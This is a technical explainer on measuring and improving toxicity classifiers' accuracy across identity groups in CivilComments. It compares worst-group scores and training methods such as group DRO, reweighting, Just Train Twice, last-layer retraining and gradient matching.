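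Koh and colleagues' version of CivilComments has 448,000 comments, usually rounded to 450,000. They use eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity has one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments, which makes sixteen groups. A comment can belong to more than one group, or to none if it mentions none of the eight identities. For example, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" belongs to two.

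A classifier could have the same accuracy for two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and overlooking insults aimed at the other. The sixteen groups separate comments by label as well as identity, so each kind of error has its own score.

The baseline was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising average loss. Over five runs it had the scores already mentioned, 92.2 per cent on average and 56.0 on the worst group. Koh and colleagues found that it did worse on toxic comments in general, and it correctly labelled only 57.4 per cent of toxic comments that mention other religions. (The figure of 56.0 is lower because it averages each run's worst group, which need not be the same group every time.)

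The low accuracy in the weak groups therefore comes from insults that the classifier missed. Koh and colleagues designed the score to detect a false association between identities and toxicity, and they argue that high worst-group accuracy implies there is none. Low accuracy can have another cause, though. Toxic comments are rare, so a classifier needs strong evidence before it flags one, and it could miss 43 per cent of the insults in a group even if it ignored identity words.

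### False alarms under balanced training

Koh and colleagues report all sixteen scores only for a model trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. The next table gives these scores. It also has two columns, calculated from the group sizes in the test set, that show the model's accuracy on all comments that mention an identity and the accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

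| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Both together | Never flagging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 76.7% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% | 74.5% | 68.5% |
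| White | 73.4% | 78.8% | 74.9% | 71.8% |

This model makes the mistake that Dixon and colleagues described. It wrongly flags 28 per cent of harmless comments that mention Black people, but only 7 per cent of those that mention Christians. The last column gives the share of comments mentioning each identity that are harmless. Across the eight identities, the false alarm rate rises as that share falls, with few exceptions.

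Balanced training helps to explain the difference from the ERM model. About 32 per cent of the test comments that mention Black people are toxic, and the training data have similar proportions. If a classifier trained in the ordinary way used only the mention, it would give such a comment a 32 per cent chance of being toxic and would not flag it at a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose that a tenth of all training comments are toxic. To balance the two labels, training must give each toxic comment nine times the weight of a non-toxic one. The same classifier would then estimate 81 per cent for a comment that mentions Black people but 48 per cent for one that mentions Christians, so the mention alone would be enough to flag only the first.

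Real models also use the rest of the text, so their errors are less extreme. A simpler classifier gets less information from that text to outweigh the identity word. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) reports 44.0 per cent accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 60.1 per cent on those that mention Muslims. These figures come from a single run of logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies, not from a fine-tuned language model, again with the two labels balanced. The test is a side experiment in a paper mostly about bird photographs.

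The 44 per cent therefore shows how poorly word counts can work for this task, not that language models have become worse since WILDS. The word-count classifier flagged more than half of the harmless comments that mention Black people. The balanced DistilBERT flagged half as many, perhaps because it takes more account of context, although the two studies also used different training methods.

### The worst of eight and the worst of sixteen

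Lees and colleagues also tested their new Perspective model on the WILDS data, after further training on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 94.2 per cent, and its "worst accuracy from the 8 subpopulations" was 82.6. Their table compares the second figure with the ERM baseline's 56.0 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the gap between average and worst accuracy shrank from 36.2 points to 11.6.

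According to their paper, however, Lees and colleagues scored eight groups, one for each identity, with toxic and non-toxic comments together. The baseline's figure is the worst of sixteen groups, because it scores each identity's toxic and non-toxic comments separately. The accuracy for an identity is a weighted average of those two scores, so the worst of eight can never be lower than the worst of sixteen for the same model. In the table above, the balanced model's worst-group accuracy is 69.2 per cent with sixteen groups and 74.5 per cent with eight.

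The program that never flags anything, and so catches no insults, is an extreme case. Its worst score among the eight identities is 68.5 per cent, above the baseline's 56.0, but its worst score among the sixteen groups is zero.

It is hard to say how much of the apparent improvement is real, because Koh and colleagues do not report the ERM model's accuracy for each identity. If the ERM model labelled 90 per cent of the harmless comments about Black people correctly and 60 per cent of the toxic ones, it would score 80.5 per cent on that identity. The new model's lead would then be about two points, close to its lead in average accuracy. The new model may well be better on minority groups, but its figure of 82.6 per cent does not establish this.

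The choice of groups also changes which one seems to need attention. Of the eight identities, the balanced model scores highest on comments that mention Christians, at 90.4 per cent, but when each identity is split into toxic and harmless comments, the worst of the sixteen groups is toxic comments that mention Christians. Harmless comments that mention Christians outnumber toxic ones almost ten to one, so missed insults barely lower the combined score.

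Merging identities can also hide failures. To get groups of at least 500 comments, Koh and colleagues combined Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities into "other religions". Perspective's accuracy had been among its lowest on comments about Jewish people, but a model with the same weakness could still do well on the combined group. They left out mental illness, one of the nine groups in the competition, because it had too few comments. Baseline accuracy seemed higher for that group than for the others, though.

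### The identity test in Plex

CivilComments-Identity, which Tran and colleagues use in the Plex study, draws on the same comments as the WILDS test but is set up differently. One difference is that the classifier trains on WikipediaTalk instead of news comments, so the site also changes between training and testing.

CivilComments-Identity also pools the comments that mention identity groups, and Tran and colleagues' measures for two-label tasks include AUROC. On such a pool, AUROC is like a subgroup AUC for one large group, "any identity". If a classifier raised every score in the pool by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, so it could fail to reveal the fault that prompted this line of research, which is that classifiers take the mention of an identity for an insult.

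The pooled score would fall if mentioning some identities raised the classifier's toxicity estimates more than mentioning others, since harmless comments about gay people might then outrank insults aimed at Christians. But a low pooled score would not show which group's comments lowered it. To find out whether the classifier treats a mention as an insult, a developer needs each group's BPSN AUC, or its false positive rate at the threshold the site will use.

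### Small groups and uncertain labels

The smallest WILDS group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 test comments. An accuracy of 57.4 per cent on that many comments has a standard error of about 2 points. Worst-group accuracy also varies between training runs. Its standard deviation was 3.6 points over five runs of the ERM model, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by 5 points.

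Taking the lowest of many scores also makes a model look less accurate than it is. If sixteen separate groups of 500 comments all had a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 66 per cent. With eight groups, it would average about 67. The real groups overlap and differ in size, but the same effect lowers the worst score when comments are divided more finely, even if the model is equally accurate on every group.

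Dividing the comments into finer groups would be useful if there were enough data. Koh and colleagues warn that models may do badly on comments that mention several identities, such as being both Black and gay, but toxic comments of this kind are too rare for a reliable estimate. They suggest generating more examples from templates, but researchers turned to real comments because templated examples were too simple.

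The identity labels are uncertain too. Crowd workers chose from lists to indicate which groups, such as genders or religions, a comment refers to, and WILDS uses the majority's answer. Workers can recognise references that a word search would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god", but they can also overlook indirect references or disagree about whether a remark concerns a group.

Errors in labelling which comments mention a group often make a classifier's accuracy look more similar across groups than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 per cent of harmless comments that mention a group and 90 per cent of other harmless comments. If a tenth of the harmless comments labelled as mentioning the group do not mention it, the measured accuracy is 72 per cent. But the errors may not be random. If raters notice a group more readily when a comment attacks it, they will miss some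 harmless mentions, and the ones they label may be unusually easy or hard to classify.

The selection of comments may add to this. Borkan and colleagues used models trained on earlier identity labels to choose some of the comments, so that workers would see enough mentions of identity groups. Those models may have favoured obvious references. Because of this selection, the share of labelled comments that mention a group does not show how often people mention it on news sites.

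Errors in the toxicity labels can make a fair classifier look biased. If raters disagree more about comments that mention Muslims, any classifier will match the majority label less often on those comments. Koh and colleagues could not test for this by training a separate model on each identity, because the groups were too small. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4 per cent of the training data. Template sentences avoid the problem because only the identity term changes and the correct label is clear. A fault that appears in both templates and real comments is much better evidence of a learned association than a low score on real comments alone.

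### One threshold for every group

The same model's worst-group accuracy can change with the threshold for labeling a comment toxic. Lowering the threshold catches more insults but also flags more harmless comments. The ERM baseline is weak on toxic comments, so a slightly lower threshold would probably raise its worst-group accuracy until harmless comments about Black or White people became the worst group. As with BERT on HANS, part of an apparent improvement can come from giving one answer more often rather than from understanding the text better.

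In the eight-comment example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.75 labels every comment about the group correctly, so its worst-group score in the style of WILDS would be 100 per cent. It still misses one of the two background insults, but this error would lower only the average, because WILDS leaves comments that mention no listed identity out of the group scores. A report therefore needs both the worst-group score and the average.

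WILDS also treats a missed insult and a false alarm as equally bad, but sites may not. If software removes comments automatically, a false alarm silences somebody who may only have mentioned their religion. If a moderator checks each flagged comment first, the same error wastes a few seconds, so a lower threshold for flagging makes more sense. But sending doubtful comments to moderators may not protect small groups. Koh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which letting a model abstain when unsure made its accuracy on minority groups even worse, which suggests the model was often confident when it was wrong about them.

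## Training methods tested on the identity groups of CivilComments

On the WILDS version of CivilComments, models given ordinary training (ERM) reach 56 per cent accuracy on the worst of the sixteen identity groups. Several other training methods raise this to about 70 per cent but lower average accuracy by one to four points. Most of these methods were designed to stop models relying on misleading clues, such as identity words, but much of the gain on CivilComments seems to come simply from giving toxic comments more weight.

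### Group distributionally robust optimisation

ERM minimises the average loss, so a group that supplies 1 per cent of the training comments has little influence on the result. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of the worst group instead. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for model weights θ that solve

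min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g. This is equivalent to

min_θ max_q [q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ)],

where the q's are group weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For any given model, the sum is largest when the worst group has all the weight. The q's correspond to the groups' shares in a subpopulation shift, so the method prepares a model for whichever mixture of the groups would be worst for it.

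Moving all the weight to the current worst group at every step can make training unstable, so group DRO moves it gradually. At each step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts θ to reduce the weighted loss. Here is one update for three groups with equal starting weights and η = 0.5:

| Group | Weight before | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | Weight after |
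|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.262 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1.284 | 0.305 |
| C | 0.333 | 1.2 | 1.822 | 0.433 |

With the usual step size of 0.01, one update would raise C's weight only to 0.335. If the losses never changed, C would have 96 per cent of the weight after 500 updates. In practice, C's loss falls as its weight grows, until another group has the highest loss.

Group DRO loses most of its advantage over ERM if training continues for too long. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the training loss of every group close to zero, so none stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues observed this with BERT on MNLI, which they divided into six groups by label and whether the hypothesis contained a negative word. After training to convergence, worst-group accuracy was 66.4 per cent with group DRO and 65.7 with ERM. When they stopped training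 early, the figures were 77.7 and 66.0, and group DRO's average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than ERM's.

Group DRO requires groups that do not overlap, so researchers cannot apply it directly to the sixteen groups of CivilComments. Koh and colleagues trained one model with two groups, toxic and non-toxic, and another with four, which also separated comments that mention Black people from the rest. They tested both on all sixteen groups. The four-group model's accuracy was 70.0 per cent on the worst group and 89.9 per cent on average. That average is 2.3 points lower than the ERM model's, or about 3,100 more errors among the 133,782 test comments. The number of extra false alarms is probably higher than 3,100, because the four-group model also detects toxic comments that the ERM model misses.

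### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler approach fixes the group weights before training. Reweighting usually draws training examples equally often from every group. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) mentions versions of both that balance only the classes and so require no identity labels. If a tenth of the 269,038 training comments are toxic, subsampling by class keeps about 27,000 toxic and 27,000 non-toxic comments and discards four-fifths of the data.

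Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to learn. On the six MNLI groups, Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting reached 64.8 per cent accuracy on the worst group, lower than ERM. They also showed that for some loss functions, no fixed weights lead to group DRO's solution. In their example with two data points, one setting of the model keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but whatever the weights, the weighted average is lower at a setting where one loss is 1.0.

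This advantage disappears on CivilComments. Koh and colleagues got 69.2 per cent accuracy on the worst group by reweighting toxic and non-toxic comments, and 69.1 per cent with group DRO on the same two groups. The four-group model's lead of 0.8 points could be due to chance, since worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.0 points over five runs.

Two more elaborate methods, CORAL and IRM, did little or no better. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the averages and covariances of a model's internal features. IRM penalises features for which different groups would need different classifiers. Koh and colleagues added each penalty to reweighting with four groups, which scored 66.2 per cent on its own. The score was 65.6 per cent with CORAL and 66.3 per cent with IRM, and in both cases they got the best tuning result with the smallest penalty they tried.

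### Just Train Twice

Identity labels are expensive because people have to read every training comment and record which groups it mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided this by using a first model's errors in place of group labels:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it labels wrongly.
3. Train a new model on data in which each of these examples appears several times and every other example once.

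The early-stopped model should have learned the shortcut, so its errors should come mainly from groups where the shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues used identity labels only on the validation set, to choose settings such as the number of repeats. For CivilComments, they trained the first BERT for two passes over the training data, then repeated the comments it misclassified six times in the data for the second BERT. The second BERT scored 91.1 per cent on average and 69.3 per cent on the worst group. Their group DRO model, trained with four groups defined by toxicity and whether the comment mentions any listed identity, scored 88.9 and 69.9 per cent.

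Each of the eight toxic identity groups was about 8.5 times as common among the first model's errors as in the training data. For the eight non-toxic groups, the ratio was below 0.1. The errors included 96.9 per cent of the worst group. Together, these figures imply that the first model mislabelled about 11 per cent of the training comments, missing about 96 per cent of the toxic comments in each identity group and wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of the non-toxic ones.

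The first model classified almost every comment as non-toxic. Repeating the misclassified comments six times made them about 43 per cent of the new training data, which nearly balanced the two classes. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the labels matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

Their experiments with bird photographs also suggest that the choice of individual examples matters little. When they replaced each error with another example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

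### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer turns the network's internal features, h, into a toxicity score, w·h + b. In last-layer retraining, researchers train the whole network with ERM, freeze everything except w and b, and refit those two on data with balanced groups. The method assumes that the ERM-trained network already has the features needed for the task but gives misleading ones too much weight.

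*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) divides the training set in two, using one part to learn features and the other to fit the classification layer. The data for the second stage should be new to the network, because a network that has memorised its training examples makes too few errors on them to learn much more. The only extra setting is the size of each part.

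*UNMASK* (2026) tested last-layer retraining on CivilComments, with groups based on ten text features that might act as shortcuts. Over three runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 70.7 per cent for BERT and 72.1 for RoBERTa, compared with 59.0 and 55.7 for ERM. Dropping one feature that had failed a causal check for BERT raised BERT's score to 71.8. RoBERTa's score, published in August 2026, is the highest recent result among the studies compared here, but it is only about 2 points above the 2021 group DRO scores, which came from different models.

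### Gradient matching

Fish, the method in Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, favours changes to the model that help several groups at once. Let Gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on group i, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the inner product G₁·G₂ is positive, a small step that reduces the loss on one group also reduces it on the other. If it is negative, the step helps one group and harms the other. The training objective is therefore

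ERM loss − γ × (average of Gᵢ·Gⱼ over all pairs of groups),

where γ sets the importance of agreement. Optimising this directly requires costly second derivatives, so Fish approximates it:

1. Copy the model.
2. Train the copy for one step on a batch from one group, then for one step on a batch from the next, in random order.
3. Move the original model part of the way towards the copy.

The order matters because the first step changes the model on which the algorithm calculates the second gradient. With two groups and step size α, the copy's average change over both orders is approximately

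−α(G₁ + G₂) + (α²/2)∇(G₁·G₂).

The first term is ordinary training, and the second increases the agreement between the groups.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small artificial dataset in which one feature predicts the label equally well in every domain, while others predict it better but only in particular training domains. ERM's accuracy was 97 per cent in training and 57 per cent in a new domain, while Fish's was 93 per cent in both.

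On CivilComments, they started from a model trained with ERM and treated the eight identities as groups, using five in each round. They report a worst-group accuracy of 72.8 per cent in their main results but 74.2 in an appendix, which also gives an average accuracy of 91.4 per cent, about a point below that of their ERM model. These results are for an earlier version of WILDS, on which group DRO scored 70.4.

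### The results side by side

The first five rows of this table come from Koh and colleagues, the next three from Liu and colleagues, the next two from Shi and colleagues and the last four from *UNMASK*. "Selection" means choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. A dash marks information missing from *UNMASK*'s results table.

| Method | Model | Groups in training | Identity labels used for | Average | Worst of 16 groups |
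|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | DistilBERT | None | Selection | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | DistilBERT | Toxicity | Selection | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | DistilBERT | Toxicity | Selection | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | DistilBERT | Toxicity × Black | Training and selection | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | DistilBERT | Toxicity × Black | Training and selection | 89.9% | 70.0% |
| ERM | BERT | None | Selection | 92.6% | 57.4% |
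| Just Train Twice | BERT | First model's errors | Selection | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | BERT | Toxicity × any identity | Training and selection | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| ERM | BERT | None | Selection | 92.5% | 58.1% |
| Fish | BERT | Eight identities | Training and selection | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| ERM | BERT | None | – | – | 59.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | BERT | Ten text features | – | – | 70.7% |
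| ERM | RoBERTa | None | – | – | 55.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | RoBERTa | Ten text features | – | – | 72.1% |

Some published scores come from tests that group the identities differently. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a gain of 2.5 per cent for its method, SCER, when the test pools the identities into four groups instead of sixteen. *UNMASK* tested SCER on the sixteen groups and measured 67.2 per cent with BERT and 67.6 per cent with RoBERTa, both lower than last-layer retraining achieved with the same models.

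### Model selection and equal tuning

Even methods that train without identity labels usually use them to choose settings. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters on two image tasks, one with birds and one with celebrity faces. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, Just Train Twice's accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent on the worst group of birds and from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent on the worst group of faces. On both tasks, it then did worse than an ERM model selected by worst-group accuracy. Two other methods that train without group labels lost between 14 and 53 points.

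"Just Train Twice" does not report this comparison for CivilComments. It selects every method, including ERM, by worst-group validation accuracy, so the 12-point gain of its method over ERM holds when both are tuned by the same criterion. The two other methods gained only 1 to 3 points.

Selecting models by worst-group accuracy is also noisy. The WILDS validation set is about a third the size of the test set, so its smallest group probably has fewer than 200 comments. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, the standard error for such a group is nearly 4 points, which is more than the difference between most of the remedies.

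Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in *Change is Hard*, training over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. They found that existing methods help with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others, and that selecting models by worst-class accuracy works surprisingly well without group labels. On CivilComments, this means comparing each model's accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments, and choosing the model whose lower accuracy is highest.

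That fits how Yang and colleagues classify the dataset. They list CivilComments under class imbalance, because few comments are toxic, and under attribute imbalance, because some identities are rarer than others. They do not list it under spurious correlation, where an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing. Their version has only 148,304 training comments, so scores on it are not directly comparable with those above.

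### More flagged comments or less reliance on identity words?

If the methods reduced a model's reliance on identity words, false alarms should fall most for the identities that had the most. If they only made the model more likely to label any comment toxic, accuracy should rise on toxic comments and fall on non-toxic ones, whatever the identity. The next table compares the ERM BERT of Liu and colleagues with the balanced DistilBERT described earlier, which Koh and colleagues trained with group DRO on two groups.

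| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic: ERM → group DRO | Toxic: ERM → group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Male | 93.0 → 88.4% | 66.6 → 75.1% |
| Female | 94.7 → 90.0% | 64.7 → 73.7% |
| LGBTQ | 82.2 → 76.0% | 72.1 → 73.7% |
| Christian | 96.3 → 92.6% | 57.4 → 69.2% |
| Muslim | 89.4 → 80.7% | 62.1 → 72.1% |
| Other religions | 93.4 → 87.4% | 62.9 → 72.0% |
| Black | 74.6 → 72.2% | 74.6 → 79.6% |
| White | 84.7 → 73.4% | 68.6 → 78.8% |

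Scores improve for all eight toxic groups and worsen for all eight non-toxic groups, as they would with a lower threshold for labelling a comment toxic. For harmless comments that mention Muslims, the false alarm rate rises from 11 to 19 per cent. The overall pattern is clear, although the two models differ in size and the ERM model's identical scores for the two Black groups may be a copying error.

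Giving toxic comments more weight has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If each toxic comment counts w times in training, a well-fitted model flags any comment that the original model would have given a probability of toxicity above 1/(1 + w). With w = 6, as in Just Train Twice, that threshold is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The simplest check on a new method would be to lower the ERM model's threshold and compare the scores. For last-layer retraining, the equivalent is to change only the bias term b and keep the feature weights fixed.

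Yang and colleagues also report a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest share of a model's positive predictions that are right. The table shows how this can happen. Among 1,000 test comments that mention Christians, about 94 are toxic. The ERM model would flag about 54 of these and 34 harmless comments, so 62 per cent of its flags would be right. The group DRO model would flag about 65 toxic and 67 harmless comments, so only 49 per cent would be right. A site that removes flagged comments automatically might reasonably prefer the ERM model, even though its worst-group accuracy is lower.

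Grouping the training comments by an identity they mention had little additional effect. When Koh and colleagues treated comments that mention Black people as a separate group, accuracy improved slightly on those comments but fell on some others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

The group DRO model in the table correctly classifies 69.2 per cent of toxic comments about Christians and 72.2 per cent of harmless comments about Black people. Changing the threshold to raise accuracy on one of these groups lowers it on the other, so a threshold change alone can hardly raise worst-group accuracy above about 71 per cent. Fish's appendix reports a model with 74 per cent accuracy on every group, which must therefore separate toxic from harmless comments better than the group DRO model for at least one of these two identities.

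It is less clear whether matched gradients are responsible. Taking equal batches from each identity also changes the training mixture, since comments that mention some identities are toxic far more often than comments that mention others. Shi and colleagues ran a control that grouped examples at random, but they did not run it on CivilComments. On satellite images, Fish scored 34.3 per cent, the random version 33.4 and ERM 31.7, so grouping by domain may have contributed only a small part of the gain over ERM.

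*UNMASK* gives some evidence that reliance on particular features also matters. LEACE, which erases information about chosen features from a model's internal representation, raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 65.5 per cent. Erasing features can also change how often a model flags comments, so this result doesn't rule out a threshold effect. Template sentences that differ only in the identity word would be a better test, because changing the threshold doesn't affect how the model ranks them by score.

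### Noisy labels

Giving difficult comments more weight also does so for mislabelled ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested this on CivilComments by adding random label errors. It compared group DRO with AFR, a form of last-layer retraining that weights examples by their loss and uses group labels only for selection.

| Labels changed at random | Group DRO, worst group | AFR, worst group |
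|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 57.2% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 50.1% | 63.3% |

With 10 per cent noise, group DRO did about as well as ERM does on the original labels. Random label errors are especially harmful when one class is rare. If a tenth of comments are toxic and a tenth of all labels are flipped, half of the comments labelled toxic are harmless. Group DRO may then keep adding weight to groups whose loss stays high because their labels are wrong. The paper attributes AFR's resilience partly to class balancing, since the sixteen groups are imbalanced largely because toxic comments are rare.

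Experiments with random errors do not cover biases that the raters share. A model may raise its worst-group accuracy by learning such a bias. To find out whether the gain remains, researchers would need new ratings for a sample of test comments, preferably from people who belong to the groups the comments mention.
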